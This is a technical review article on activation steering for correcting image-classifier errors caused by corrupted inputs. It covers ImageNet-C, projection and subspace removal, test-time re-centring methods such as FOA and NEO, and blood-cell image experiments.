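# Activation steering as a defence against corrupted inputs

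## Input corruptions, hidden activations and steering vectors

Activation steering changes a trained neural network's behaviour without changing its weights. While the network runs, an engineer adds a vector to the intermediate results it computes for an input, or subtracts one from them. Most work on the method concerns language models, where it can shift the topic or tone of a text. A smaller group of researchers uses it to correct errors caused by corrupted inputs. For example, a network that recognises a dog in a sharp photograph may fail on a blurred copy, and a language model may wrongly answer a question that contains typing errors. If the blur or typing errors shift the intermediate results in a consistent direction, subtracting that shift should restore the right answer.

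A corruption is a change to an input that should not change the right answer. Some corruptions are accidental, such as sensor noise, motion blur or a typing mistake. Others are deliberate, such as a misleading word on a label, or a hidden pattern that triggers a wrong answer an attacker has trained into the network. The usual remedy is further training on corrupted examples, but this tends to help only with the corruptions in the training set. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, trained an image classifier further on 10,000 photographs with Gaussian blur. Accuracy on new blurred photographs rose from 64.9% to as much as 75.3%, but it barely changed on photographs with Gaussian noise. Steering needs no training run and often only a few hundred examples. But if retraining on blur barely helps with noise, there is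 little reason to expect a single fixed vector to do better. This casts doubt on transfer, meaning how well a correction estimated on one corruption, task or model works on another.

### A benchmark for corrupted images

Much of the evidence on images comes from ImageNet-C, a test set that Hendrycks and Dietterich described in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). They took the validation photographs from ImageNet, a standard object-recognition collection, and applied 15 main types of corruption in four groups: noise (Gaussian, shot, impulse), blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom), weather (snow, frost, fog, brightness) and digital effects (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression). Each type has five levels of severity, so there are 75 corrupted versions of every photograph. Because a program generates them all, every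 corrupted image has an exact clean counterpart. Most steering vectors against corruption are built from such clean-corrupted pairs.

The benchmark's main score, mean corruption error, divides a network's errors on each corruption type by those of AlexNet, a 2012 network, and averages the ratios, scaled so that AlexNet scores 100. ResNet-50, a common later network, misclassifies 23.9% of clean images against AlexNet's 43.5%, or 55 errors for every 100 that AlexNet makes. Its mean corruption error is 76.7, so it loses much of its lead over AlexNet when the images are corrupted.

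ImageNet-C measures average performance over corruptions that do not depend on the network being tested, whereas adversarial robustness is performance under the worst small perturbation an attacker can compute for a particular network and image. The difference matters for steering because fog changes every photograph in roughly the same way, while an attacker has no reason to perturb them all alike.

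Hendrycks and Dietterich also discourage training on the benchmark's corruptions, since they want to test how a network copes with corruptions it hasn't seen. Estimating a steering vector from ImageNet-C pairs uses those corruptions, even though it changes no weights. In that respect, comparing a steered network with an untouched one is uneven.

### Layers, tokens and the readout

A neural network computes its answer in layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new ones. The vector of numbers that a layer computes for an input is called an activation, written h below, and often has hundreds or thousands of entries. Transformers, the design behind language models and many vision models, keep a separate activation for each token. A token is a word or part of a word in text, and a square patch of the image in a vision transformer. For example, a 384×384-pixel photograph cut into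 16×16-pixel squares gives 576 patches. Vision transformers usually also add a CLS token, which does not correspond to any patch, and use its final activation to classify the image.

A transformer layer computes an update and adds it to the activation it receives. The running sum for each token is called the residual stream. A vector added at layer 10 is therefore still in the sum at layer 20 unless a layer in between cancels it, and the layers in between compute their updates from the shifted values. Where the vector is added also matters. Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, found that the later layers of vision transformers change the individual patches only a little and mostly gather information into the CLS token. A correction to the patches probably has to come before that gathering is finished.

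The readout turns the last activation, h, into an answer. The simplest and most common readout has a vector w and a constant b for each class. It computes each class's score, w·h + b, by multiplying the matching entries of w and h, adding up the products and adding b, then returns the class with the highest score. ResNets and other convolutional classifiers have no tokens, but they also end with one activation per image and a linear readout.

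### From patching to a corruption direction

Suppose a network gives the right answer for a clean photograph but the wrong one for a foggy version of it. Researchers use activation patching to find where in the network the fog causes the error. They run the network on the clean photograph and store its activations, then run it on the foggy one and replace the activation at a chosen layer and token with the stored one. If this restores the right answer, the fog's effect on the answer passes through that activation. Replacing the activations of all tokens in a layer trivially restores the clean answer, so the informative experiments replace one token or one component at a time.

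Patching cannot serve as a defence, because anyone who has the clean photograph has no need to classify the foggy one. Steering keeps the operation and puts an estimate in place of the missing clean activation. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, draw the line in the same place: patching intervenes on activations for analysis, steering for adaptation. For pair i, call the difference between the corrupted and the clean activation dᵢ. Patching amounts to subtracting dᵢ. Steering subtracts the average of such differences over other inputs:

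v = mean(h_corrupted − h_clean)

This v is the corruption direction at the layer in question. The examples behind it form the calibration set, which usually also serves for choosing the layer and the strength of the correction. (Where pairs are lacking, the average of a batch of corrupted inputs minus a stored average of clean ones can stand in.)

The whole approach assumes that a corruption shifts different inputs in nearly the same way. Write dᵢ = v + eᵢ, where eᵢ is whatever is peculiar to pair i. Over the calibration set the eᵢ average to zero by construction, and so

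mean |dᵢ|² = |v|² + mean |eᵢ|²

The left side is the average squared displacement that the corruption causes. Subtracting v removes the first term on the right and leaves the second, and no other fixed vector leaves less. Steering therefore comes close to patching when the second term is small. If that term is large, v may be useless, even though it can always be computed as the average of the differences.

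Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, give a similar account of activations in language models. They treat each activation as a shared direction scaled by an input-specific amount, plus an offset common to all activations, plus noise. If the noise is independent across inputs and has zero mean, averaging reduces it and leaves the shared direction plus the offset, which then has to be subtracted separately. Clean-corrupted pairs avoid this extra step because the offset cancels within each pair, along with much of what depends on the image's content.

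### Origins in language models

Researchers did arithmetic on internal representations before they used it to steer language models. *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to image generators in which a shift along one direction produced smiling faces, and to word2vec, a set of word vectors that could be added and subtracted to solve analogies. In 2022, Subramani and colleagues found steering vectors for a language model by gradient descent, which they had to repeat for every new vector. Turner and colleagues computed their vectors by subtraction instead.

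The method, activation addition, runs the model on two short prompts such as "Love" and "Hate", takes the difference between their activations at one layer, multiplies it by a coefficient and adds the result to the model's activations as it processes the user's prompt. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult and the steered one with a declaration of love. The choice of layer made a large difference. In GPT-2-XL, a vector for the topic of weddings worked at the first layer, worked best around layer 6 and became less effective at later layers. At its best, more than 90% of the continuations mentioned weddings, against about 2% without steering.

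Because two prompts differ in more ways than the intended one, *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Rimsky et al., 2023) averages the activation differences over hundreds of pairs to reduce noise in the vector. The formula for v above is the same, with corrupted and clean inputs in place of contrasting prompts. The method is still in use, and *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compares it with random vectors of equal length. This control would also be sensible in work on corrupted inputs, because if a random vector restored as many answers as v, the improvement could not be attributed to the estimated direction.

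*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) describes a known weakness of contrastive activation addition, which is that the method adds a fixed vector regardless of how much of the property an activation already has. As a defence against corruption, it therefore applies the full correction even to a clean input, which has nothing to remove.

### Subtraction, projection removal and subspace removal

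Subtraction is the method of the language-model work with the sign reversed:

h′ = h − αv

The steering strength α sets how much of the direction v is subtracted, and α = 1 removes the average displacement. Just before a linear readout, steering changes each class's score by −α(w·v). This change is the same for every input, so steering there only adjusts the constants b, which favours some classes over others regardless of the input. At an earlier layer, the same vector can affect different inputs differently because the later layers are not linear.

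Projection removal deletes only the part of an activation that lies along the corruption direction. With u = v/|v|, the direction scaled to length one,

h′ = h − α(h·u)u

The dot product h·u measures how far the activation extends along u, and setting α = 1 removes that component entirely. If a corruption adds a multiple of u, full removal sends the clean and corrupted activations to the same point whatever the size of that multiple, so a direction estimated at one severity can work at others. Full removal also discards anything useful that the clean activation had along u. *SwordBench* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for removing properties from image representations, uses full projection removal partly because it leaves no α to tune. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) uses a one-sided version, which acts only where h·u is positive, and varies α to trade suppression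 of the corruption against accuracy on clean images.

A corruption may also move activations along several directions, as when blur at different severities has different effects. Kirti and Zylberberg (2026), in *Signal-Noise Factorization Isolates Nuisance Variation into Removable Subspaces*, stack the differences dᵢ from many images and corruptions as the rows of a matrix and apply singular value decomposition (SVD). SVD returns perpendicular directions in order of how much of the total squared length of the differences each one captures. The first k of them span the corruption subspace. With these k directions as the columns of a matrix U,

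h′ = h − αUUᵀh

where Uᵀ, the transpose of U, measures the component along each direction and U puts the components back together for subtraction. Kirti and Zylberberg remove the subspace completely (α = 1) from 512-entry activations just before an unchanged linear readout, and vary k from 0 to 50. If one shared shift dominates the differences, the first column of U lies close to u or its opposite, and k = 1 gives nearly the same result as projection removal. A larger k catches more of the corruption and takes more of everything else.

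### An example in two dimensions

In a small example, a network's last activation has two entries, and the readout returns A if the first is positive and B otherwise. Clean inputs of classes A and B have activations (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and a corruption adds v = (−3, 4) to both. The vector v has length 5, so u = v/5 = (−0.6, 0.8). A second corruption, absent from the calibration set, adds (3, 4). The results with α = 1 are as follows.

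| Input | Activation | No steering | After subtraction | After projection removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean A | (2, 0) | A | (5, −4): A | (1.28, 0.96): A |
| Clean B | (−2, 0) | B | (1, −4): A, wrong | (−1.28, −0.96): B |
| A, first corruption | (−1, 4) | B, wrong | (2, 0): A | (1.28, 0.96): A |
| B, first corruption | (−5, 4) | B | (−2, 0): B | (−1.28, −0.96): B |
| B, second corruption | (1, 4) | A, wrong | (4, 0): A, wrong | (2.56, 1.92): A, wrong |

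For the corrupted A, h·u = (−1)(−0.6) + (4)(0.8) = 3.8, and subtracting 3.8u from (−1, 4) gives (1.28, 0.96). Both operations restore the lost prediction. Recovery is the share of lost predictions that steering restores, which here is one out of one.

Subtraction also turns the clean B into an A. Steering can therefore reduce accuracy on clean inputs, or change answers that were previously stable. A smaller α would avoid this. The corrupted A crosses back over the boundary when α is above 1/3, and the clean B stays on its own side when α is below 2/3, so α = 1/2 corrects the A without changing the B. Real networks have thousands of inputs at different distances from the boundary, and there may be no α that works for all of them. An alternative is a gate, a rule that decides at run time whether to steer. A robot controller can also use feedback to adjust the correction continuously.

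Projection removal leaves both clean answers unchanged, but it moves the clean activations closer to the boundary, from a distance of 2 to 1.28, because v lies partly along the first entry, which separates the classes. If the corruption had added (−3, 0), projection removal would have deleted the first entry and all the information about the class with it.

Both operations fail against the second corruption, and they even increase the first entry, the one that causes the error. Adding (3, 4) to the calibration set and removing the subspace that the two corruptions span would not help either. In two dimensions that subspace is the whole plane, so every activation would become (0, 0) and every input would be classified as B. A real network has many more dimensions, but it gradually suffers the same loss as k grows.

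### Recognising a corruption and repairing it

Removing a direction that clearly identifies a corruption can recover little of the lost accuracy. Zaigrajew and colleagues tested this on SigLIP, a network that matches images with text, using 500 clean-corrupted pairs per direction and the final activation of each image. For shot noise and frosted-glass blur from ImageNet-C, a threshold on the component along v separated corrupted images from clean ones perfectly. Removing that component recovered about 4% of the lost accuracy for shot noise and 9% for the blur. The best of the other ways of estimating a direction recovered 7% and 19%.

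The same network and formula gave quite different results for transparent text watermarks, with recovery of 89% for one combination of watermark and object class and 81% for another. A watermark is the same overlay every time, so the shared term |v|² plausibly makes up most of the displacement. Noise and blur destroy different details in different photographs, and some of that detail may be lost before the final activation, in which case no operation there can restore it.

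*SwordBench* also shows that projection removal can reduce accuracy on inputs that lack the property being removed. On CelebA, a collection of face photographs, Zaigrajew and colleagues removed 39 attributes one at a time and measured how well a classifier could still tell male from female faces. With difference-of-means directions from the vision network DINOv2, accuracy on faces without the attribute fell by about 15 percentage points on average. Directions from a linear support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest gap between two groups, caused almost no loss. CelebA has no pairs of the same face with and without, say, a moustache, and 99.96% of the faces with moustaches are male. The difference between the two averages must therefore include much of the difference between men and women, which probably explains part of the drop in accuracy. Synthetic corruptions avoid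 this problem because they allow exact pairs, though a corruption direction can still overlap with the directions that separate the classes.

A recovery figure alone is therefore not enough to judge a defence, and four questions apply to every case. First, did the researchers estimate the direction from exact pairs or from loose averages, how many examples did they use, and did they choose the layer and strength on data separate from the test data? Second, at which layer and from which tokens did they remove the direction, and which of the three operations did they use? Third, how much did the correction reduce performance on clean inputs? Fourth, how well did the correction transfer to other severities of the same corruption, to different corruptions, and to other tasks or models?

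## Image classifiers re-centred on corrupted photographs

A camera in fog takes foggy photographs but no clear copies of them, so nobody can compute the differences dᵢ for those scenes. An engineer can still compare the average activation over a stream of unlabelled images that share a corruption with a clean average, and use the difference to correct activations. This is a form of test-time adaptation, which covers any adjustment of a deployed network to the unlabelled inputs it receives. Most test-time adaptation methods continue training some of the weights, but a few only correct activations.

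### Batch normalisation

The earliest results on ImageNet-C came from batch normalisation, a layer found in most convolutional classifiers. For each channel of the activation (one feature measured at every position in the image), the layer subtracts a mean μ and divides by a standard deviation σ. It computes μ and σ from the current batch during training, then uses fixed values from the training set afterwards. Those values describe clean images, so on foggy ones the layer's output has the wrong centre and spread.

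Two groups replaced the fixed values with ones computed from the corrupted images. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, computed the new values from all 50,000 images of each corruption and severity. This cut the mean corruption error of a ResNet-50 from 76.7 to 62.2 and raised its average accuracy on corrupted images from 39.2% to 50.7%. It classifies 76.1% of clean images correctly, so the change recovered about 31% of the lost accuracy. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, reached 48.7% with only 32 images.

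Replacing the mean is a form of steering. If σ stays the same, the new output (h − μ_corrupted)/σ equals the usual output (h − μ_clean)/σ minus (μ_corrupted − μ_clean)/σ. This subtracted term is a corruption direction built from loose averages. The network subtracts it with α = 1 at every batch-normalisation layer, identically at every position in the image. Replacing σ also rescales the activations.

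Averages over very few images are unreliable, so Schneider and colleagues blended them with the clean ones:

μ = (N·μ_clean + n·μ_corrupted) / (N + n)

Here n is the number of corrupted images, and N is the number of images the clean values count as. The variances were blended in the same way. With blending, a single corrupted image was enough to lower the mean corruption error to 71.4, and eight lowered it to 65.0. Without blending (N = 0), the network needed about eight images to match its uncorrected score.

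Benz and colleagues also found that μ and σ were nearly the same for two batches of different clean photographs, but differed more between clean and noisy versions of the same photographs. For random batches, at least, these averages reflect the corruption more than the objects in the pictures.

The benefit depends on the network. Across 25 standard ImageNet classifiers, the mean corruption error typically fell by about 10 points. It barely changed (51.7 to 51.6) in a ResNeXt-101 trained on 3.5 billion Instagram photographs before ImageNet, and it rose slightly in a larger version of that network. Training on so many images may already keep the internal averages stable, which would leave nothing to correct.

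Schneider and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with group normalisation, which does not depend on other images in the batch, and measured a mean corruption error of 72.4. This is better than the 76.7 of the batch-normalised network without correction, but much worse than its 62.2 with correction. They suggest that corruption also shifts activations in networks without batch normalisation, but that no layer represents the shift in a form that is easy to replace. Vision transformers have the same problem, because their layer normalisation works on one token at a time and stores no averages over images.

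### Shifting the final activation of a vision transformer

For transformers, an engineer has to collect the averages separately. Niu, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Test-Time Model Adaptation with Only Forward Passes*, did this as one part of a method called FOA (forward-optimization adaptation). They call the part "activation shifting", and it has four steps:

1. Before deployment, run some clean, unlabelled images through the network and store the average m of their final CLS activations. FOA gave stable results from about 32 images upwards.
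2. For each batch of test images, compute the average a of their final CLS activations.
3. Update a running mean of the test activations, r ← 0.1a + 0.9r.
4. Replace each final activation h in the batch with h − (r − m) and pass it to the classifier.

In the notation used so far, r − m is the current estimate of the corruption direction v, and the method subtracts it with α = 1.

The running mean in step 3 is essential when images arrive one at a time. The average activation of a one-image batch is just that image's activation, so without the running mean, step 4 turns every activation into m and the network gives the same answer for every image. Niu and colleagues measured 0.1% accuracy in this setting, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. With the running mean, accuracy was 59.0%, almost the same as with batches of 64.

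The other part of FOA is a prompt: three extra token vectors that enter the transformer together with the image patches. For each batch, an evolutionary search tries 28 candidate prompts and scores them on two quantities. One is the confidence of the predictions. The other is how closely the mean and standard deviation of the CLS activations match stored clean values at every layer. Niu and colleagues tested the two parts separately on ViT-Base, a mid-sized vision transformer, at the highest severity of ImageNet-C:

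| Version | Accuracy | Calibration error | Time for 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 55.5% | 10.5% | 119 s |
| Activation shifting only | 59.1% | 12.7% | 120 s |
| Prompt only | 65.4% | 3.3% | not given |
| Both | 66.3% | 3.2% | 3,386 s |

Shifting adds 3.6 points by itself but only 0.9 on top of the prompt, so the prompt accounts for most of FOA's total gain of 10.8 points. Results for the whole method are therefore weak evidence about the shift. Much of the difference may arise because shifting changes only the last activation, whereas the prompt acts from the first layer onwards and the search for it favours candidates that bring the averages at all layers back to their clean values. But the search needs 28 passes through the network for every image, while shifting takes almost no extra time.

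Shifting made the network more accurate but worsened its calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

### Centring without clean images

Activation shifting still requires a few clean images. Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues (2025), in *NEO*, do without them. Their method replaces the last linear layer of the network with one that keeps a running mean r of the activations it receives and subtracts all of it. For the i-th batch, with average activation aᵢ, the update is

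r ← ((i − 1)/i)·r + (1/i)·aᵢ

h′ = h − r

All batches count equally, and there is no strength or learning rate to tune. The result is the same as activation shifting with the clean average m set to zero.

The argument for setting m to zero comes from neural collapse, a pattern that can appear when training continues long after a network fits its training set. The activations of each class contract towards a single point. These class points lie at equal distances from their common centre, separated by equal angles, and the readout vector w of each class lines up with its own class point. In theory, the common centre and the constants b are zero for networks trained with the standard cross-entropy loss, weight regularisation and equally frequent classes. The corruption direction is then the mean of the corrupted activations, and each score reduces to w·h, the product of the two vectors' lengths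 and the cosine of the angle between them. Because the readout vectors have equal lengths under collapse, the predicted class depends only on these angles. A shift common to all images distorts the angles, and centring the activations corrects them.

Murphy and colleagues tested this on ViT-Base with Gaussian noise. The cosine between an image's clean and noisy activations averaged −0.44. Subtracting the true difference between the noisy and clean means raised it to 0.51, and subtracting the noisy mean alone raised it to 0.49. Assuming that m is zero therefore made little difference here, even though the network was far from full collapse (their measure of variation within classes was 0.51, and full collapse would give 0). A further correction for each class, which would require the labels, raised the cosine only to 0.64.

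The assumption need not hold elsewhere. Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *The Batch Size Can Be One*, point out that where zero falls in an activation space depends on how the network is built. ReLU, a common operation, replaces negative numbers with zero, so no activation is negative, and layer normalisation adds a learned offset. ResNet-50's final activations come from ReLU, so their mean cannot be zero. NEO raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 23.7% to 25.7%, while a variant that also updates batch normalisation reached 31.5%. It is unclear how much of the gap comes from the off-centre activations, because the variant also corrects earlier layers. However, the variant lost accuracy on five of the 15 corruptions, including all three kinds of noise, while NEO lost accuracy on none.

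### Accuracy gains and class bias

With 512 images per corruption at the highest severity, NEO raised ViT-Base's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 55.6% to 59.2%. A smaller transformer improved from 39.6% to 43.2% and a larger one from 61.1% to 63.1%. On CIFAR-10-C, which applies the same corruptions to small images from ten classes, ViT-Base improved from 80.4% to 82.4%. It also gained one or two points on artistic renditions and sketches of ImageNet objects, so the method's benefits extend beyond synthetic corruptions. On a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for embedded devices, NEO was the only method in the comparison that increased neither running time nor peak memory.

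Gains varied widely between corruptions. Accuracy on reduced-contrast images rose from 32.6% to 58.2%, which accounts for nearly half of the total gain. The other 14 corruptions gained 2.0 points on average, with fog at 5.4 and each type of noise at 0.7. Niu and colleagues measured 85.2% on clean images for what appears to be the same ViT-Base. Measured against that figure, NEO recovers about 12% of the lost accuracy overall, 49% for contrast, 5% for frosted-glass blur and 2% for shot noise. The blur and noise figures are close to the 9% and 4% that projection removal achieved on SigLIP, where the researchers had exact pairs, so the lack of pairs is evidently not the main obstacle for these corruptions.

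Centring turns the noisy activations far towards the clean ones but corrects few answers. This can happen because subtracting a fixed vector just before the readout only adjusts the constants b, and if they all change by nearly the same amount, the order of the scores stays the same. Most of the shift from Gaussian noise must therefore raise or lower all the scores about equally, and only the part that favours some classes over others affects the answers.

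Corruptions do produce such a bias. In *Panda*, Deng, Bao and colleagues (2025) measured it in CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing its final activation with those of short class descriptions. They added up, across classes, the differences between each class's share of the predictions and its share of the images. All 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C raised this total well above its value for clean images.

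### What the average of a stream contains

Within a clean-corrupted pair, the object cancels. In a stream it cancels only if the classes are as evenly mixed as in the clean reference. Let p be the share of a class in the stream, m_class the clean average for that class and m the clean average over all classes. If the corruption shifts every class by v, a long stream gives

r − m = v + Σ p·(m_class − m)

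where the sum runs over all classes. The second term is zero for an even mix. Otherwise it points towards the frequent classes, and subtracting it counts against them.

Centring assumes an even mix of classes. Over a stream with a settled mean r, the values of h − r average to zero, so the average score of each class is its constant b. If the constants are zero, all classes receive the same average score. This is right when a corruption has made a network answer "beaver" too often, but when most of the photographs really are of beavers, it removes part of the evidence for the correct answer.

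In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, the clean activations of A and B were (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and the corruption moved them to (−1, 4) and (−5, 4). With equal numbers of A and B, the stream's mean is (−3, 4), and subtracting it restores both classes exactly. If nine images in ten are A, the mean is (−1.4, 4) and the corrected A lies at (0.4, 0), barely on its own side of the boundary. If every image is A, the corrected activation is (0, 0), and the readout returns B every time. It would also have returned B without any correction, so the correction doesn't help here, however many images the stream contains.

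### Short, uneven and mixed streams

NEO usually needs few images. Murphy and colleagues found that a mean from one image improved ViT-Base by 1.5 points on the remaining images of ImageNet-C, and that images beyond the first 64 added little. After 512 images, accuracy on the rest was about 57% whether the 512 had arrived singly or in batches of up to 64. When images arrive singly, NEO does not work on the first one, because it subtracts the image's activation from itself and the readout receives only zeros.

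The effect of uneven classes is harder to judge from the published tests. Murphy and colleagues estimated the mean from 50 images of a single class and still improved accuracy on the other 999 classes by more than 3 points. This fits the formula, because the unwanted term points towards one class and, under neural collapse, affects the scores of all the others about equally. But the term should harm the class that supplied the images, and the test leaves that class out. A classifier on a security camera that sees the same kind of object all day would have its mean estimated from one class and then be used mostly on that class.

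When Niu and colleagues tested streams in which images arrive class by class, the accuracy of the full FOA method fell from 66.3% to 62.1%, still above the uncorrected model's 55.5%. They did not report results for activation shifting alone on these streams. A long run of one class should affect it strongly, because its running mean gives most of its weight to the last few batches.

Hwang and colleagues explain that larger batches do not solve the problem, because when a class arrives as one long run, even a large batch consists mostly of that class. In their tests with single images, changing only the order greatly affected some methods that retrain normalisation weights. EATA, for example, averaged 62.2% accuracy on a vision transformer with shuffled images and 45.6% with images sorted by class. Their own method, OriTTA, scored 65.6% with shuffled images and 66.2% with sorted ones. It also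 updates weights, but it takes its reference points from the classifier and from synthetic images before the stream begins, so the order of the classes cannot distort them. The comparison did not include NEO or activation shifting.

Corruptions can also change over time. NEO's equal weighting is then a disadvantage, because old fog stays in the average after the weather has cleared. A variant for changing conditions uses

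r ← (1 − λ)·r + λ·aᵢ

with a weight λ for the newest batch. Murphy and colleagues ran it through the 15 corruptions in random order, with 512 images of each and no signal at the changes. Of the values they tried, the largest, λ = 0.5, worked best, with 56.6% against 53.3% for λ = 0, which leaves the network uncorrected. A large λ follows the corruption quickly, but it also makes the mean depend on the classes in the last one or two batches. For the full FOA method there is a comparable test in *FOZO* (2026), where the accuracy over a sequence of corruptions rose from 55.6% to 61.3%. That is about half of the gain that Niu and colleagues had measured with each corruption separately, although the sequence also contained fewer images of each.

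When a stream mixes different corruptions, its mean contains the average of their shifts, which may fit none of them. Schneider and colleagues shuffled all corruptions and severities of ImageNet-C into one set and computed the batch-normalisation values from that. The error rate was 61.1% without the correction and 60.9% with it, so almost all of the benefit disappeared. Full FOA kept more of its advantage in a stream of 15 mixed corruptions, at 62.0%, but most of that may again be due to the prompt. Related corruptions interfere less. When Murphy and colleagues applied the mean from one corruption to images with another, it worked well within some groups, such as the noises and the blurs. Removing several directions at once, which researchers have tried on blood-cell images, can also cover more than one corruption.

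### Clean images

When every image in a stream is clean, activation shifting needs no gate, because r approaches m and the correction shrinks towards zero. Niu and colleagues measured 85.17% accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs before applying the full FOA method and 85.11% after. Schneider and colleagues likewise found no improvement from computing batch-normalisation statistics on clean test images, and accuracy approached its usual level as the batches grew. NEO's correction does not shrink in this way, because it subtracts the clean mean too, which is harmless only if that mean is zero or affects all classes alike. Murphy and colleagues evaluated NEO on four collections of shifted images but no clean one, so its effect on accuracy for clean images is unknown.

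A clean photograph in the middle of a foggy stream is harder for all three methods. By then the running mean reflects the foggy images, so the clean image receives the full correction for fog. The clean tests of FOA and batch normalisation used only clean images, so they do not measure this effect.

### Substitutes for clean partners

Deng and colleagues address the class problem by destroying the objects before they take the average. They cut a batch of 100 corrupted images into patches of 32×32 pixels, shuffle the patches of all images together and assemble ten new pictures from them. These pictures show no recognisable object but still contain the noise or blur. The method runs them through CLIP and subtracts their average activation, multiplied by a strength β, from the activation of each original image. This raised accuracy from 59.0% to 61.6% on CIFAR-10-C and from 24.5% to 26.2% on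 ImageNet-C, and it reduced the class bias for all 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C. Shuffling patches only within each image worked less well, presumably because many patches of the same object together still indicate its class.

The gains are modest, and a simple model in the same paper may explain why. Suppose the scrambled activation has a correlation of ρ with the corruption's contribution to the original and none with the object's. The best β then reduces the corruption to √(1 − ρ²) of its size, so a correlation of 0.6 still leaves 80% of it. Scrambling also introduces an error because the method doesn't subtract an average over scrambled clean pictures, so its vector includes whatever CLIP computes for any jumble of patches, corrupted or not.

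Another option is to create pairs from the corrupted images themselves. *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie* (2026) corrupts each image a second time and trains small additional modules on the pairs of once-corrupted and twice-corrupted images. Both images in a pair show the same object, so the mix of classes no longer matters in the same way. But this method requires a training run and relies on the second corruption moving the activations in much the same way as the first.

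## Blood-cell images and the transfer of corrections between corruption types

To correct several corruptions at once, Kirti and Zylberberg removed a whole subspace from the activations of a blood-cell classifier. They also tested whether the directions for one corruption help against another. They trained a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on BloodMNIST, which contains 17,092 images of single blood cells in eight classes, such as neutrophils, lymphocytes and platelets. All are normal cells from people without infection or blood disease, according to *MedMNIST v2* (2021), which describes the collection. The standard split has 11,959 training, 1,712 validation and 3,421 test images.

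The corruptions imitate faults in the microscope, the slide or the image file. *MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024) includes eleven for these images: JPEG compression, pixelation, defocus blur, motion blur, higher and lower brightness, higher and lower contrast, altered saturation, stain deposits and air bubbles. Each has five severities, so every image has 55 corrupted versions. None of the corruptions adds random noise, which steering handled worst in photographs, so the experiment doesn't show how well steering corrects noise in blood-cell images.

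The network classified 97.81% of the clean test images correctly, but only 57.93% of the corrupted ones on average.

### Removing directions from an ordinary network

Kirti and Zylberberg applied SVD to the differences between clean and corrupted 512-entry activations for all 55 versions of every image. They then deleted the first k directions, raising k from 0 to 50 in steps of five.

Kirti and Zylberberg subtracted the average of all the differences before the SVD. The directions therefore describe how the differences vary between corruptions, severities and images, and a shift common to all eleven corruptions may stay in the activations. One-vector centring would remove such a shift, but they report no comparison with it.

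In the ordinary network, accuracy fell as k increased because corruptions such as blur or a change in brightness move a cell's activations largely along the directions that distinguish cell types. Deleting those directions removes much of the evidence for the right answer. The average activations of the eight cell types span a subspace of at most eight dimensions, which Kirti and Zylberberg call the signal subspace. This subspace contained 61.0% of the squared displacement caused by the corruptions, compared with the roughly 1.6% expected in eight of 512 dimensions if the corruptions moved activations in random directions.

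### A penalty on noise in the class directions

To reduce this overlap, Kirti and Zylberberg trained a second network with a penalty based on signal-noise factorisation. The term comes from a theory of how well a linear readout can learn from the activity of neurons, which Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung (2024), in *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure*, developed for brains and artificial networks alike. With unlimited training examples, the readout's error rate in their formula depends on only two quantities:

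error = (1/π)·arctan √(1/f + 1/s − 1)

Signal-signal factorisation, f, is high when the network represents different properties of the input along perpendicular directions with equal variance. Signal-noise factorisation, s, is high when the noise lies outside the directions that represent those properties.

The penalty targets the noise term in s. Let p_c be the share of class c in the training images and m_c its average activation. Kirti and Zylberberg write the penalty with matrices, but it reduces to

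penalty = Σ p_c² · Var(h·m_c)

where the sum runs over the classes and Var is the variance within classes, so differences between class averages don't count. The dot product h·m_c measures how far an activation extends along the average of class c. The penalty is large when cells of the same type differ much along these class directions. It leaves differences along all other directions alone.

Training added this penalty, with a weight of 0.1, to the usual classification loss. The training images were flipped, rotated and cropped, but included none of the eleven corruptions. Any benefit under corruption therefore had to carry over from the ordinary variation among cells.

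Even before any projection, the penalised network classified 61.03% of the corrupted images correctly, 3.1 points more than the ordinary network. The largest gain was 5.7 points, on defocus blur. Kirti and Zylberberg treat its accuracy on clean images, 97.43%, as equal to the ordinary network's 97.81%. But the 0.38-point gap is about three times the larger of the two networks' standard deviations over three training runs, so the penalty probably reduced clean accuracy slightly.

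A similar penalty for signal-signal factorisation did not help; accuracy on corrupted images was 57.27%. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, that penalty produced the highest values of s but lowered accuracy, so a high s evidently does not guarantee a better classifier.

### Recovery with known and unknown clean partners

In the penalised network, removing directions raised accuracy substantially:

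| Network | Images used to estimate the directions | k = 0 | k = 10 | Larger k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised | test | 61.0% | 76.4% | about level |
| Penalised | validation | 60.9% | 69.3% | gradual decline |
| Ordinary | test or validation | 57.9% | lower | further decline |

The 76.4% would correspond to a recovery of about 42%, but it is little guide to how a usable defence would perform, because Kirti and Zylberberg needed the clean version of every test image to compute those directions, and clean versions are not available in practice. The validation directions recovered about 23% of the lost accuracy. They come from other cells, as they would in a laboratory that corrupts some stored images and then applies the correction to new ones.

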